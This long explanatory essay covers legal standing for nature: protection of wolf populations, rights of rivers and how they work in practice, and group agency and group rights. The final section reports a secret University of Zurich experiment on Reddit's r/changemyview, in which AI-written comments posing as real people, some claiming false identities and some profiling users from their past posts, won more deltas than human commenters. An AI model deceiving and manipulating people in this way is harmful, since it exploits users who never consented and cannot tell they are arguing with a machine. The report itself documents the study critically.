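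Hunters and ranchers need to know which rules apply, and a highway is easy to find on a map. But the highway has no effect on which wolves breed with which, so it marks the edge of the population only roughly.

In 2009 the Service ended federal protection for the Rocky Mountain wolves everywhere except in Wyoming, whose management plan it didn't trust. The next year Donald Molloy, a federal judge in Montana, ruled that the Service couldn't protect only part of a segment, which was the problem Hogan had identified. Congress overrode Molloy in 2011 through a budget law, so for a time the wolves' protection ended at the Wyoming state line.

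In 2011 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service drew a boundary around the recovered wolves of the Great Lakes, classified them as a separate population segment, and removed their protection. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency may separate a healthy population from a listed species, but must first determine what happens to the remaining animals. Otherwise it could remove protection from the strongest population and leave the other wolves too few or too scattered to qualify for protection by themselves.

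By 2024 wolves had spread across the Rocky Mountain line into neighbouring states, and the Service found that those inside it were no longer discrete from those outside. It accepted a larger segment covering the western United States, then decided that this population wasn't in enough danger to list. In August 2025 Molloy set that decision aside, partly because the Service had not properly considered how much of their historical range wolves had lost.

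## Who speaks for a river or forest, and whether it has helped

Conservation groups brought the lawsuits over the protection of wolves. To have standing, which is the right to bring a case, in an American court, they had to show that the government's decision harmed their own members. The law professor Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and oceans, so that someone could sue on their behalf instead.

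### What it takes to hold a right

Stone didn't mean that nobody could ever fell a tree. He meant that a public body should review what people do to a forest, and that three further conditions should hold:

- someone can bring a case in the forest's own name;
- the court takes account of the injury to the forest itself;
- any remedy benefits the forest.

A polluted stream met none of these conditions under the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges have built up case by case. In general, only landowners downstream could sue. If a mill did $100 of damage a year to each of a hundred landowners, the total was $10,000, but each landowner might decide that $100 was not worth a lawsuit. If some did sue, the court weighed their losses against the mill's costs and did not count the harm to the fish. If they could prove only $3,000 of damage, the mill could pay them that amount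 and go on polluting, and none of the money had to be spent on cleaning the stream.

Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for threatened rivers, as they already appoint guardians for people who can't manage their own affairs and trustees for bankrupt companies. Any friend of a river could apply to be its guardian. The guardian would sue in the river's name, and damages would go into a trust fund for its repair.

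Stone argued that a guardian could tell what a river needs, much as he could tell from dry soil and yellowing grass that his lawn needed water. He said he was surer of that than an attorney general could be about whether "the United States" wanted to appeal against a judgment. This is a good answer to the objection that guardians must guess more than other lawyers do, but it works best for damage that nearly everyone recognises, such as poisoning. The lawn is a less clear case, because many grasses turn brown in a dry summer and recover by themselves, so watering may serve the owner's wish for a green lawn rather than a need of the grass.

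Stone admitted in a footnote that judgements about a natural object's needs become less certain as the object gets larger. It is easier to say that a stand of pines "wants" the smog stopped than that the mountain or the planet does. He also saw that unclear boundaries would cause trouble in court. If the guardian of a stream lost a case, the guardian of the whole river system might sue the same polluter again. He suggested bringing all the guardians into one case, probably in the court of the guardian responsible for the largest threatened object.

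### Mineral King

While Stone was writing, the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, was trying to stop Walt Disney's company from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The resort would have cost $35 million and had room for 14,000 visitors a day. The club wanted to sue as a representative of the public, so it chose not to argue that its own members used the valley.

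The Sierra Club lost by four votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). The majority held that an interest in a problem doesn't give a group standing, however long it has had that interest. Justice William Douglas dissented and cited Stone. He thought the case should have been called *Mineral King v. Morton*, and that people who knew the valley well from hiking, fishing or camping there were its "legitimate spokesmen". He also thought the government agencies in charge of such places were too influenced by the industries they regulated, though not corrupt.

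The majority left the club free to go back and show that its members used the valley, and the club did so. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park in 1978. So American law can protect a place without giving it rights, as long as somebody visits it, but it offers much less protection to the hundred plants on ledges that nobody visits.

### Four ways to choose a spokesman

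The Whanganui River in New Zealand has an office of two people, Te Pou Tupua, to act in its name. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, the government nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly. Both must act in the river's interests. They also run a fund that the government started with NZ$30 million.

Colombia's Constitutional Court first intended the Atrato River to have one guardian from the state and one from the communities along the river. The communities objected that a single delegate couldn't speak for Indigenous and Afro-Colombian people from the headwaters to the delta. They set up a body of fourteen guardians from seven organisations, and this body shares the role with the environment ministry.

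Bangladesh's High Court made the National River Conservation Commission, a body under the shipping ministry, the guardian of every river in the country. Ecuador's constitution lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights, instead of appointing a guardian.

| | Who may act | Who pays | Who answers for harm the river does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui | an office of two people | a fund, which can take money from any source | the office, with some exclusions |
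| Atrato | a ministry and fourteen community guardians | the state; the community guardians have no budget of their own | not settled |
| Bangladesh | one government commission | the state | not settled |
| Ecuador | anyone | whoever brings the case | nobody, since nature has rights but no duties |

In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state in India, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. It made three officials their guardians, including the state's most senior civil servant. The state government appealed to India's Supreme Court, asking whether the families of people who drown when the Ganges floods could now sue the river, and whether the guardians or the state would have to pay. It also pointed out that both rivers flow on through other states, where its officials have no power. The Supreme Court suspended the order that July.

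Stone thought a river's trust fund could pay for such harm. But if a river has a fund of $30 million and a flood does $100 million of damage, the victims get less than a third of what they lost and nothing remains for the river. Liability makes sense partly because it encourages people to be careful, which a river can't be. It seems better to hold liable whoever runs the dams and maintains the banks.

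New Zealand's Parliament dealt with much of this liability problem in advance. The two people who hold the Whanganui River's office aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith. Parliament also excluded some of the liabilities the river would have had as the owner of its bed, and left the Crown with some of the Crown's own liabilities. So careful drafting can largely solve the problem that stopped the Indian order, though judges deciding a single case may not be well placed to do it.

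### Are the rivers cleaner?

About forty rivers, lakes and other freshwater systems had legal rights by 2025, according to *Granting legal rights to rivers fails to halt pollution, SEI report warns* (Reissland Lichman, 2026). Little research has examined whether those rights have helped them. *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, 2026), written for the Stockholm Environment Institute, compares Colombia's Atrato with the rivers of Bangladesh. The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed eleven people, six about Bangladesh and five about Colombia. They took no water samples, and some of their figures come from a single interview.

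They found little evidence of lasting improvement in the Atrato. One interviewee estimated that mining had damaged about 50,000 more hectares of the basin since the 2016 ruling. The restoration projects they describe cover roughly 7,300 hectares, or about 15% of that area. Seed Daily (2024) reported that illegal barges were still churning up the riverbed for gold. Meira, in *The Atrato River Was Given Rights*, cites recent studies that found mercury in the river's sediment and fish.

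Mining might have spread even faster without the ruling. The price of gold more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, and new armed groups moved into areas that the FARC guerrillas had left. Nobody has compared the Atrato with a similar river that has no rights to see whether the ruling made a difference.

The ruling gave the communities more influence. They persuaded officials to hold meetings in the basin instead of Bogotá, and to plan around local farming seasons. But the fourteen guardians control no money, and some have taken the role at personal risk. The other half of the guardianship is a ministry, so the arrangement also depends on who wins elections. In June 2026 Colombians elected a president, Abelardo de la Espriella, who had promised more oil and gas production.

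In 2022, Bangladesh's commission had 48 officers and a yearly budget of about $400,000, or about $400 for each of the 1,008 rivers on its list. If someone reports pollution, the commission can recommend action to the relevant ministry, but it can't punish the polluter. The High Court had issued 17 directives to help enforce the ruling, but they became non-binding in 2020 after a company appealed. A survey that cost nearly seven times the commission's annual budget identified 37,000 people and firms occupying riverbanks illegally, but the commission decided not to publish their names.

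The Daily Star (2026) still lists the rivers around Dhaka, including the Turag, where the case began, among the most polluted in the country. At least about 3,000 factories discharge untreated waste into them, and fines haven't stopped this. Eco-Business' *Bangladesh's 'polluter pays' push stalls amid court delays* reports that the environment department collected less than half of the compensation it had demanded from polluters since 2010, partly because many appealed.

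Poorer people have found it harder to resist. One of the directives ordered the commission to remove illegal occupants from the Turag within 30 days. In Inside Climate News' *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems*, Alison Dyke, who worked on the Stockholm study, said officials treated people in informal riverside settlements as encroachers and polluters, and "they've been cleared". Officials can find a riverside shack quickly, and its owner probably has no lawyer, whereas tracing a chemical to one factory among thousands and then winning the appeal can take years. The settlers were also among the people who knew the river best, so on Douglas's view they should have been speaking for it.

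### A forest that won

Los Cedros is a cloud forest reserve in north-western Ecuador, home to Andean bears and the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. The government had granted a state mining company concessions covering about two-thirds of the reserve, and the local municipality, Cotacachi, sued. In November 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that mining there would violate the forest's rights, cancelled the company's environmental permits and banned mining throughout the reserve. The judges reasoned that officials must take precautions when an activity might wipe out species or destroy an ecosystem, even if the science is uncertain.

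The court could stop the mining at Los Cedros because one company needed permits and was willing to obey a judge. Many of the miners on the Atrato never had permits, so a court has none to cancel, and sending officials to remove the miners can be dangerous. Los Cedros was also still mostly intact, and protecting a forest is much easier than removing mercury from a river.

One forest is weak evidence, and the judges also relied on people's rights to water and consultation, so nature's rights may not have decided the case. Still, the contrast suggests that legal rights help most when the threat is an official decision that a court can reverse, and much less when it comes from people who already ignore the law.

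### Whose interests does a guardian voice?

A sceptic can say that a river has no opinions, so anyone who claims to speak for it is speaking for themselves. The majority in *Sierra Club v. Morton* had a similar worry and didn't want the courts open to people who only wished to "vindicate their own value preferences". Reason's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a review of the book version of Stone's article, likewise defended standing as a way to keep out people with no real interest in the dispute.

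This can happen even where anyone may sue, as in Ecuador, because the government can sue too. In 2011 the government used nature's rights to get a court order against illegal small-scale gold miners in Esmeraldas province, and soldiers destroyed their machinery. The next year the government signed a contract for a huge open-pit copper mine in the south. Opponents of that mine sued on nature's behalf and lost.

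Stone replied that other representatives can be selfish too, and that the law deals with this by supervising them. A court could remove a guardian who had a conflict of interest. He conceded that a river's guardian would need closer supervision than most, because no human beneficiary has a personal reason to check the accounts, and he suggested that the attorney general provide it, as with charities. Douglas's remarks about agencies supply another reply, which is that officials and companies with interests of their own make decisions about a river even when it has no guardian.

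The Whanganui's law contains some good safeguards of this kind. New Zealand's auditor-general audits the river's office, and the office can't sell the riverbed that the Crown handed over. Officials must also consider a project's effects on the river even if the office consents to it, whereas they normally ignore the effects on anyone who has consented in writing.

These safeguards can stop a guardian from taking bribes or making private deals, but they can't settle an honest disagreement about what is good for a river. Douglas's list of people who should be able to speak for a river included a zoologist and a logger, who may want opposite things. In New Zealand, settlers introduced trout for sport, and trout eat native fish. An angler and a botanist could sincerely disagree about whether a river is better off with trout, and the river's condition doesn't show which of them is right.

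So the objection is partly correct. A guardian defends a view of what the river should be like, rather than reporting the river's wishes. This hardly matters for mercury and sewage, because every honest guardian would hold the same view, but it matters a lot for trout, where the best protection is probably to have several guardians who disagree with each other and have to explain their decisions in public. The Atrato's arrangement is closer to this than a single commission.

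### States that ban personhood

Several American states have ruled out giving nature legal rights. Ohio's legislature barred nature from suing in the state's trial courts in 2019, the same year Toledo's voters gave Lake Erie rights. In Orange County, Florida, 89% of voters approved rights for local waters in November 2020. The state legislature had banned such measures a few months earlier, and in 2022 a judge dismissed the first lawsuit brought in the waters' name.

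Idaho and Utah went further, each denying personhood to rivers and AI in the same law. Idaho's 2022 law denies it to "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids any government body in the state from recognising personhood in bodies of water, land, plants, animals, AI, the weather or objects in space, among other things.

Stone mentioned in 1972 that computers might also have rights one day, so the grouping isn't new. But the reasons for refusing rights to an AI differ from the reasons for refusing them to a lake. If an AI were a legal person, it could perhaps own money and sign contracts, and the company that built it might try to shift the blame for harm onto it. A lake can't do such things without a human representative, so the worry is who that representative will be and how much power they will have. Someone could therefore sensibly support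 one half of Utah's ban and oppose the other.

Utah's legislature had already created a commissioner in 2023 to plan the recovery of the Great Salt Lake. The lake has shrunk badly, mainly because farms and towns take water from the rivers that feed it. The commissioner can argue for the lake within the government but can't sue the government in the lake's name.

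## Can a crowd act, and can a group be harmed?

Some groups of people seem to have views of their own, unlike a lake, which needs a commissioner or a guardian because it has none. A company, for example, can stick to a policy for longer than any of its current staff have worked there. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that such groups are agents separate from the people in them. A queue or the speakers of a language can't make decisions as a company can, so if others owe them anything, it must be for a different reason.

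### What a group needs to be an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that he and Pettit had worked out. An agent has:

- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- states that motivate it, which serve as its desires or goals;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

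If you want tea and believe there is some in the kitchen, you go there. The conditions for agency don't include having a brain, so a robot or a firm might meet them. But an agent's beliefs have to be reasonably consistent. Someone who believed both that there was tea and that there wasn't couldn't sensibly act on those beliefs, and a group can easily end up in this position.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses a court of three judges to illustrate the problem. A defendant is liable for damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

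| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not. By majority vote, there was a valid contract, the defendant broke it, and the defendant isn't liable. This needn't be rare. If each of the three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views about the contract and the breach, it happens about 9% of the time (6 cases out of 64). For a very large court, the figure approaches 25%.

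List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group wants a rule that works for any consistent views its members hold, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. When the questions are connected like the judges' were, no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers.

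So to answer all three questions consistently, the court has to overrule a majority on at least one of them. It could vote on the contract and the breach and deduce the verdict, in which case the defendant pays. Or it could keep the majority's verdict and overrule the majority on the contract or the breach. If it votes only on the verdict, the defendant goes free, but the court has no agreed reasons.

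List and Pettit also describe three workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose buying the guard. But two of the three workers accept each claim. If the company votes on each claim and follows the results, it will buy a guard that none of its owners thinks it should buy.

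This is a good reason to think that a group's view isn't always shorthand for its members' views. Sceptics such as the philosopher Jan Narveson insist that only individuals can literally reason or make decisions. Narveson could correctly say that the three workers chose a rule and then chose to obey it. But anyone predicting whether the company would call an electrician would need to know what the rule produced, because polling the workers on whether to buy the guard would give the wrong answer.

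### A company, a queue and a public

Most companies meet the three conditions. They have accounts and reports that represent their situation, targets that motivate them, and staff who carry out decisions. Their boards can also notice when one policy contradicts another.

Treating a company as an agent can make a practical difference. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case failed because English law then required them to show that at least one very senior person was personally guilty. List calls this a responsibility gap and argues that the law can close it by holding the company itself responsible. This seems right for the ferry, where the fault lay largely in how people's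 jobs fitted together, though it would be bad if managers could then escape blame by pointing at the company.

A queue at a bus stop does much less. Everyone in it wants to board, but each person wants their own seat. They do share a rule against pushing in, which they enforce by glaring at anyone who breaks it. If the bus doesn't come, though, the queue has no way of deciding to share taxis. Two people in it might decide to, but then those two people are the agents.

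A public fails to be an agent mainly because nobody can repair its contradictions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well vote against it. A party that hopes to govern has to revise one of these commitments, and it has meetings and leaders to do that. Opinion polls can show the same three majorities among the public, but the public has no meeting where it could notice the conflict. A referendum lets the public decide one question, but the government then has to make the answer fit with everything else.

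Cooperation isn't enough for group agency either. List doesn't count strikers, or villagers who work together to provide something they all need, as group agents, because the decisions remain with the individuals. A trade union that calls a strike under its own constitution does count. By this standard, the villagers of Törbel probably formed a group agent too, because they had articles and votes, but repairing the corrals together would not have been enough to make them one.

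### What crowds will and won't do

A mob is harder to classify. In 1895 the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that people in a crowd lose their individual judgement and become suggestible and savage. If he was right, a crowd would be less of an agent than its members are alone.

The psychologist Stephen Reicher tested this idea by studying a riot. In April 1980 police raided a café in St Pauls, a poor district of Bristol with a large Black population. A crowd gathered, fought the police and drove them out of the area for several hours. Reicher interviewed participants and compared their accounts with other reports of the day to learn who joined in, what they attacked and where they stopped.

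The violence had clear limits. People attacked the police and a bank, but mostly left homes and locally owned shops alone. Cars could still drive through, and when someone broke the window of a passing bus, others in the crowd disapproved. The crowd chased the police to the edge of St Pauls and no further. The targets matched how participants described themselves. According to The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds*, they said they were members of the St Pauls community, and for some of them this meant being oppressed by the police, exploited by financial institutions and poor in a wealthy city.

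Reicher concluded that people in a crowd keep their sense of who they are. They start to think of themselves as members of a group, and work out from this what members do. *The evolving normative dimensions of “riot”* describes the later version of his theory, in which this shared identity both lets people act together and limits what they will do.

One riot can't establish a general theory, and people who have just taken part in one have good reason to present it as principled. The pattern of damage is harder to invent. Neighbours with the same grudges might still have produced it by acting separately, but the reaction to the broken bus window suggests that they were holding each other to a standard.

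Later studies looked at how such a group forms. In *The Battle of Westminster*, Reicher traced how students at a London demonstration in November 1988 became involved in a violent confrontation with the police, and how the conflict spread. *Crowds context and identity*, an ethnographic study of the poll tax riot, reports that relations between the groups involved changed during the event.

*Crowd action as intergroup process* (1998) found that police officers saw all crowds as potentially dangerous and, once fighting began, saw everyone in the crowd as equally dangerous. Their tactics also made it hard to tell people apart, so they treated the crowd as a single mass, which often helped to escalate the conflict. If mounted police charge both a marcher with a pushchair and a marcher with a brick, two people who had little in common now share the experience of being charged. The edge of a crowd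 can therefore depend partly on where outsiders think it is, and treating a crowd as a single group may help to turn it into one.

The St Pauls crowd was more than an aggregate, because its members held each other to shared standards. It also had something like a shared goal and a shared picture of its enemies. But it had no procedure for reaching a single decision when its members disagreed. If half had wanted to burn the bank and half had wanted to protect it, they would probably just have fought. This makes the crowd a poor candidate for an agent under List and Pettit's conditions, though a crowd that held a meeting and chose marshals could become one.

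### Blaming strangers for not organising

It seems odd to blame a loose group for failing to act if it can't decide anything. The philosopher Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of people can nevertheless be morally responsible.

In one of Held's cases, a few strangers are sitting in a subway carriage when one passenger attacks another. No one could safely stop the attacker alone, but several of them together easily could. They obviously should, but they sit and watch. Held thought we can blame the collection of passengers for this. In another case, three passers-by find a man trapped and bleeding under a collapsed building. They could free him in any of several ways if they all worked together, but they argue about which is best until it is too late. Held thought we can blame them for not turning themselves into a group that could choose a method, but not for failing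 to use a particular one, since none was obviously right.

Schmid defends a similar conclusion in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. He argues that strangers can be collectively blameworthy if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. In his view, this knowledge, rather than organisation, is central to collective agency.

Held later wrote in a 1998 article that a random gathering's responsibility is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, because people who calmly watch someone drown don't divide the responsibility between them. The correction is fair, because if ten onlookers each bore a tenth of the blame, ninety more would reduce each person's share to a hundredth, which is absurd.

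It is less clear that the collection bears any blame beyond its members' individual shares. Each passenger on the subway could have stood up and said, "If you two help, I'll grab his arm." If one woman had said this and the others had ignored her, she would have done nothing wrong, and blaming "the passengers" would be unfair to her unless it meant only the others. So Held's cases show that people can have a duty to organise and that "I couldn't have done it alone" is a bad excuse, but not that an unorganised group is itself to blame.

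### Their right or its right

Whether a loose group can have rights depends partly on what rights are for. On one theory, a right gives its holder control over what someone else has to do. Adina Preda, who accepts this theory, concludes that a group can have rights only if it has a procedure for making decisions. On the rival theory, rights protect interests, and a group can have rights without being able to make decisions, just as a baby can.

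The political philosopher Peter Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, distinguishes two conceptions of group rights. A *corporate* right belongs to the group as a single entity, while a *collective* right belongs to the members jointly, although none of them has it alone. Someone who believes in a corporate right has to think that the group itself matters morally, but someone who believes in a collective right only has to think that its members do.

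Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known conditions for a collective right in 1986:

1. People's interests justify placing someone else under a duty.
2. What they have a right to is a public good, and it serves interests they have because they belong to the group.
3. No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

Jones's example is a city with dangerous traffic, where pedestrians want a network of safe walkways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the walkways cost £2 million a year and are worth £60 a year to each of 50,000 pedestrians. The city can't have a duty to spend £2 million a year to give one person a £60 benefit. But together the pedestrians would gain £3 million a year, so they may have a claim that none of them has separately. Jones thinks this shared interest is enough to make them a group for this purpose, even without a leader, a membership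 list or a sense of belonging.

Critics think this approach applies too easily. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that it treats stamp collectors and nations alike, as individuals with an interest in common. That doesn't seem fatal, because stamp collectors' shared interests are weak and so are any claims based on them. Adding interests together is more worrying, because if numbers alone created rights, 50,000 drivers who each wanted to save a minute could outweigh a hundred pedestrians who wanted to stay alive. A defender of collective rights therefore also needs individual rights that a large group can't override.

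Some groups fit the corporate idea better. Jones gives the example of a football club that drops a member from the team because he is playing badly. This is in the club's interest and against his own, so the club's interest can't just be the sum of what its members want for themselves. The corporate idea also makes better sense of old grievances, such as the Whanganui iwi seeking redress for what the Crown had done to earlier generations. Their claim is easier to explain if the iwi is one lasting group than if it is a new one each generation.

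Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that Raz and Jones treat the idea that only individuals ultimately matter like "a religious principle". He prefers John Rawls's approach, which treats whole peoples as entities with rights. He is right that philosophers often assume this individualism without arguing for it. List and Pettit assume it too, even though they think companies really are agents, and they hold that group agents should have only those rights that are good for individuals. So whether a group is an agent is a separate question from whether it matters morally. An oil company can be a very capable agent and deserve little protection for its own sake, while the speakers of a threatened language may deserve a lot even though they don't form an agent.

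List regards group agents as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics, and he tentatively argues that AI systems might qualify for limited rights and legal personhood, as companies do. A language community wouldn't qualify in this way, because it makes no decisions that it could be responsible for.

### A language nobody forbids

Suppose two thousand people in a valley speak a language of their own. Nobody stops them from speaking it, but the government runs the schools, courts and broadcasts only in the national language. Parents who want their children to find work gradually stop speaking their own language at home, and eighty years later its last speaker dies.

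This resembles the case of the hundred plants that died of old age without being replaced, because an AI had taken the ground where their seedlings could have grown. In both cases every member keeps its ordinary freedom, but the group disappears because no new members replace the old ones. The individualist about ecosystems had trouble saying what was wrong with the plants' extinction, apart from the loss to people, but the speakers are an easier case.

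When a language declines, many of its speakers lose something themselves. An old woman, for example, can end up with nobody to talk to in the language she thinks in, and grandchildren who can't follow her stories. The number of possible conversations also falls faster than the number of speakers. If a language goes from a hundred speakers to fifty, the number of pairs who can speak it together drops from 4,950 to 1,225, a loss of about three-quarters. A family that switches to another language may gain on balance, but it makes the old one less useful for everyone who keeps it.

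The philosopher Denise Réaume calls a language a participatory good, meaning one that a person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. Clean air is not a participatory good, because it would be just as good for you if you were the only person breathing it. Réaume argues that if there is a right to a participatory good, it must belong to a group. James Morauta replied that it is logically possible for a single speaker to have a right to make everyone else talk to him. Jones answers that this would give one person authority over other people's lives that those people themselves lack. So the case for giving the right to a group rests partly on the moral assumption that people are equals.

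The harm doesn't quite reduce to harms to the members taken one at a time. No single speaker's interest is strong enough to oblige the government to train teachers and print schoolbooks, so an official who checked two thousand claims separately could reject them all and conclude that nobody had a complaint. Together, the speakers' interests may well be enough, since a school for two thousand speakers is easier to justify than one for three. But all the interests that count towards this obligation belong to individual people, even though they are interests in something people can only have together.

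Would any harm be left over if the speakers gave up the language freely, knowing what they were losing, after linguists had recorded every word? The legal philosopher Miodrag Jovanović thinks groups can have value that doesn't depend on what they do for their members, so he could say that something important would still have been lost. Michael Hartney, who thinks only individual lives have ultimate value, would disagree unless somebody's life was worse for it. Many people would find the loss sad, but it is hard to say who would have been wronged.

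If the language community had a strong right of its own to continue, parents who raised their children in the national language would violate that right, and the community might be entitled to stop them. Few defenders of minority languages want this. Réaume limits the rights she proposes to claims against outsiders, and Will Kymlicka, a leading liberal defender of minority rights, is reluctant to let groups restrict their own members. Supporters of the corporate right can reply that parents' freedom outweighs it, but then the right adds little to what the speakers could already claim jointly.

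The collective account has some trouble with changes in a group's membership. Dwight Newman objects that if a right belongs jointly to the current members, every birth and death creates a new right-holder. Jones thinks this hardly matters as long as later members have much the same interests. When a language is lost, the speakers' descendants are among those who mind most, and they may spend years trying to revive it from recordings. They can have a complaint because, unlike the plants' seedlings, they exist.

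### Destroying a group "as such"

International law seems to go further and treat some groups as victims in themselves. The 1948 Genocide Convention applies to anyone who commits certain acts with the aim of destroying a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The aim needn't be to destroy all of the group, because an intent to destroy it "in part" is enough.

The words "as such" were a compromise. Some delegates wanted to list motives, such as racial hatred, and others feared that a list would let killers claim a different motive. Courts have since taken the words to mean that the perpetrator targets people because they belong to the group. In the 1998 case of Jean-Paul Akayesu, a mayor, the international tribunal for Rwanda concluded that the victim of genocide is the group itself and not only the individual. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights organisation, explains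 in a legal brief that the intent to destroy the group is separate from the intent behind each act. A man who murders a neighbour from a protected group over a debt doesn't commit genocide, because he intends to kill but not to destroy the group.

Two of the five kinds of act listed in the Convention needn't injure any existing member's body: imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. A government that took every child from a people and raised them elsewhere could end that people without killing anyone. The Convention therefore closes a gap that a rule about individual bodies would leave, similar to the one that let the hundred plants die out.

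An early draft of the Genocide Convention also covered cultural genocide, including bans on a group's language, but the delegates voted to remove it. The loss of the valley's language would therefore not count as genocide, and neither would a ban on speaking it, unless the ban was part of an attempt to destroy the people physically or biologically.

The protected groups needn't have clear edges. Neither treaties nor case law define them precisely, as another brief by Al-Haq (2025) notes, partly because ideas like "ethnic group" are imprecise. The Rwandan tribunal defined an ethnic group as one whose members share a language or culture, but Tutsi and Hutu largely shared both. The tribunal relied instead on the fact that Rwandans treated the Tutsi as a distinct group and that the state recorded ethnicity on identity cards. The distinction between the two groups was largely a human creation,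 but the killers used it to choose their victims, and it would have been perverse to deny the Tutsi protection because it had no basis in nature.

The phrase "in part" also needs a limit. *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja* quotes a 2004 appeal judgment from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which requires that the perpetrator target the whole group or a substantial part of it. That case concerned Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than seven thousand Muslim men and boys. The judges counted the roughly 40,000 Muslims of the Srebrenica area as a substantial part of Bosnia's Muslims, and took into account that the community could hardly re-establish itself without its men.

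The words "as such" describe what the perpetrator intends, and someone can intend to destroy a group whether or not the group has moral standing apart from its members. The words therefore don't commit the law to corporate rights, although the Akayesu judgment reads as if they do. The collective account can also explain why genocide is worse than the same number of unconnected murders, because the survivors lose both their families and the shared life they had as members. The account has more difficulty when no one survives to suffer that loss. A defender can reply that the dead had an interest in their people's survival and that the killers defeated it. That seems plausible, since many people care a great deal about what happens to their community after their own death.

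A group must be an agent to commit genocide, though a people can be the victim of it without having any organisation. *‘Where is my mind?’* asks how a state can have genocidal intent when it is a legal construct with no mind in any real sense. List and Pettit would look for the intent in the procedures by which the state forms and carries out its policies. Gaja notes that a state and the people acting for it can differ in whether they have this intent. A United Nations inquiry into Darfur, for example, found no genocidal intent on the part of Sudan's government but left open that some individuals had it.

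### Which loose groups have claims

A loose group seems to have a claim of its own when its members share an important interest in something they can have, or justify demanding, only together. Speakers of a minority language meet this test, and so do peoples and religious communities, including those without a government or a church. Pedestrians can meet it too, although they have almost nothing else in common.

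A peaceful demonstration also qualifies while it lasts. One person can't hold a mass march, and an officer who made the marchers pass one at a time, a minute apart, would prevent the march even though everyone got through. A queue mostly doesn't qualify, because if someone pushes in, each person behind loses a place and can complain about that individually. A public has some joint claims, such as a claim to an honest election, but it has no single will, so nobody wrongs that will by ignoring a poll. People born on a Tuesday have no claim as a group unless somebody starts to treat them as one, which might soon give them a shared interest in being left alone.

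Such claims don't need an exact boundary. If 2,000 of the 50,000 pedestrians turned out to be drivers who never walked, the rest would still stand to gain £2.88 million from walkways costing £2 million, and the city would have the same duty. An exact boundary is needed only when the right gives each member something to use, like permission to fish in certain waters, because then somebody has to decide who may fish.

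The idea of a collective claim hardly applies to forests and species, because it requires members who can have an interest in what they share, and an oak has no evident interest in being part of a wood. It does apply to groups of people, including the members of an online forum. Someone can wrong them jointly by destroying what they share, even if nobody can say exactly who belongs and no member has a complaint strong enough on its own.

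## Undisclosed AI in online communities and the question of consent

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with users of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. People post an opinion there and invite strangers to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even slightly, awards the successful commenter a "delta". The forum has almost four million users, who come and go as they like and mostly know each other only by made-up names.

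### Four months of secret arguments

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to a hundred of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the replies came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post the AI wrote sixteen replies, an AI judge picked the best, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted it, typically about fifteen minutes after the original post. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

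The accounts often claimed to be particular kinds of people. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts and found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity or experience, though some of these claims were as ordinary as having a job in tech. The figure is approximate because they had a language model label the comments and checked only a sample themselves. The archive may be incomplete, since The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments.

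The team measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The human figure includes careless comments, whereas the AI posted the best of sixteen attempts. But the personalised replies did better than about 99% of regular commenters, so the AI seems to have been unusually persuasive. Profiling people made almost no difference, since the first two rows are well within each other's margin of error.

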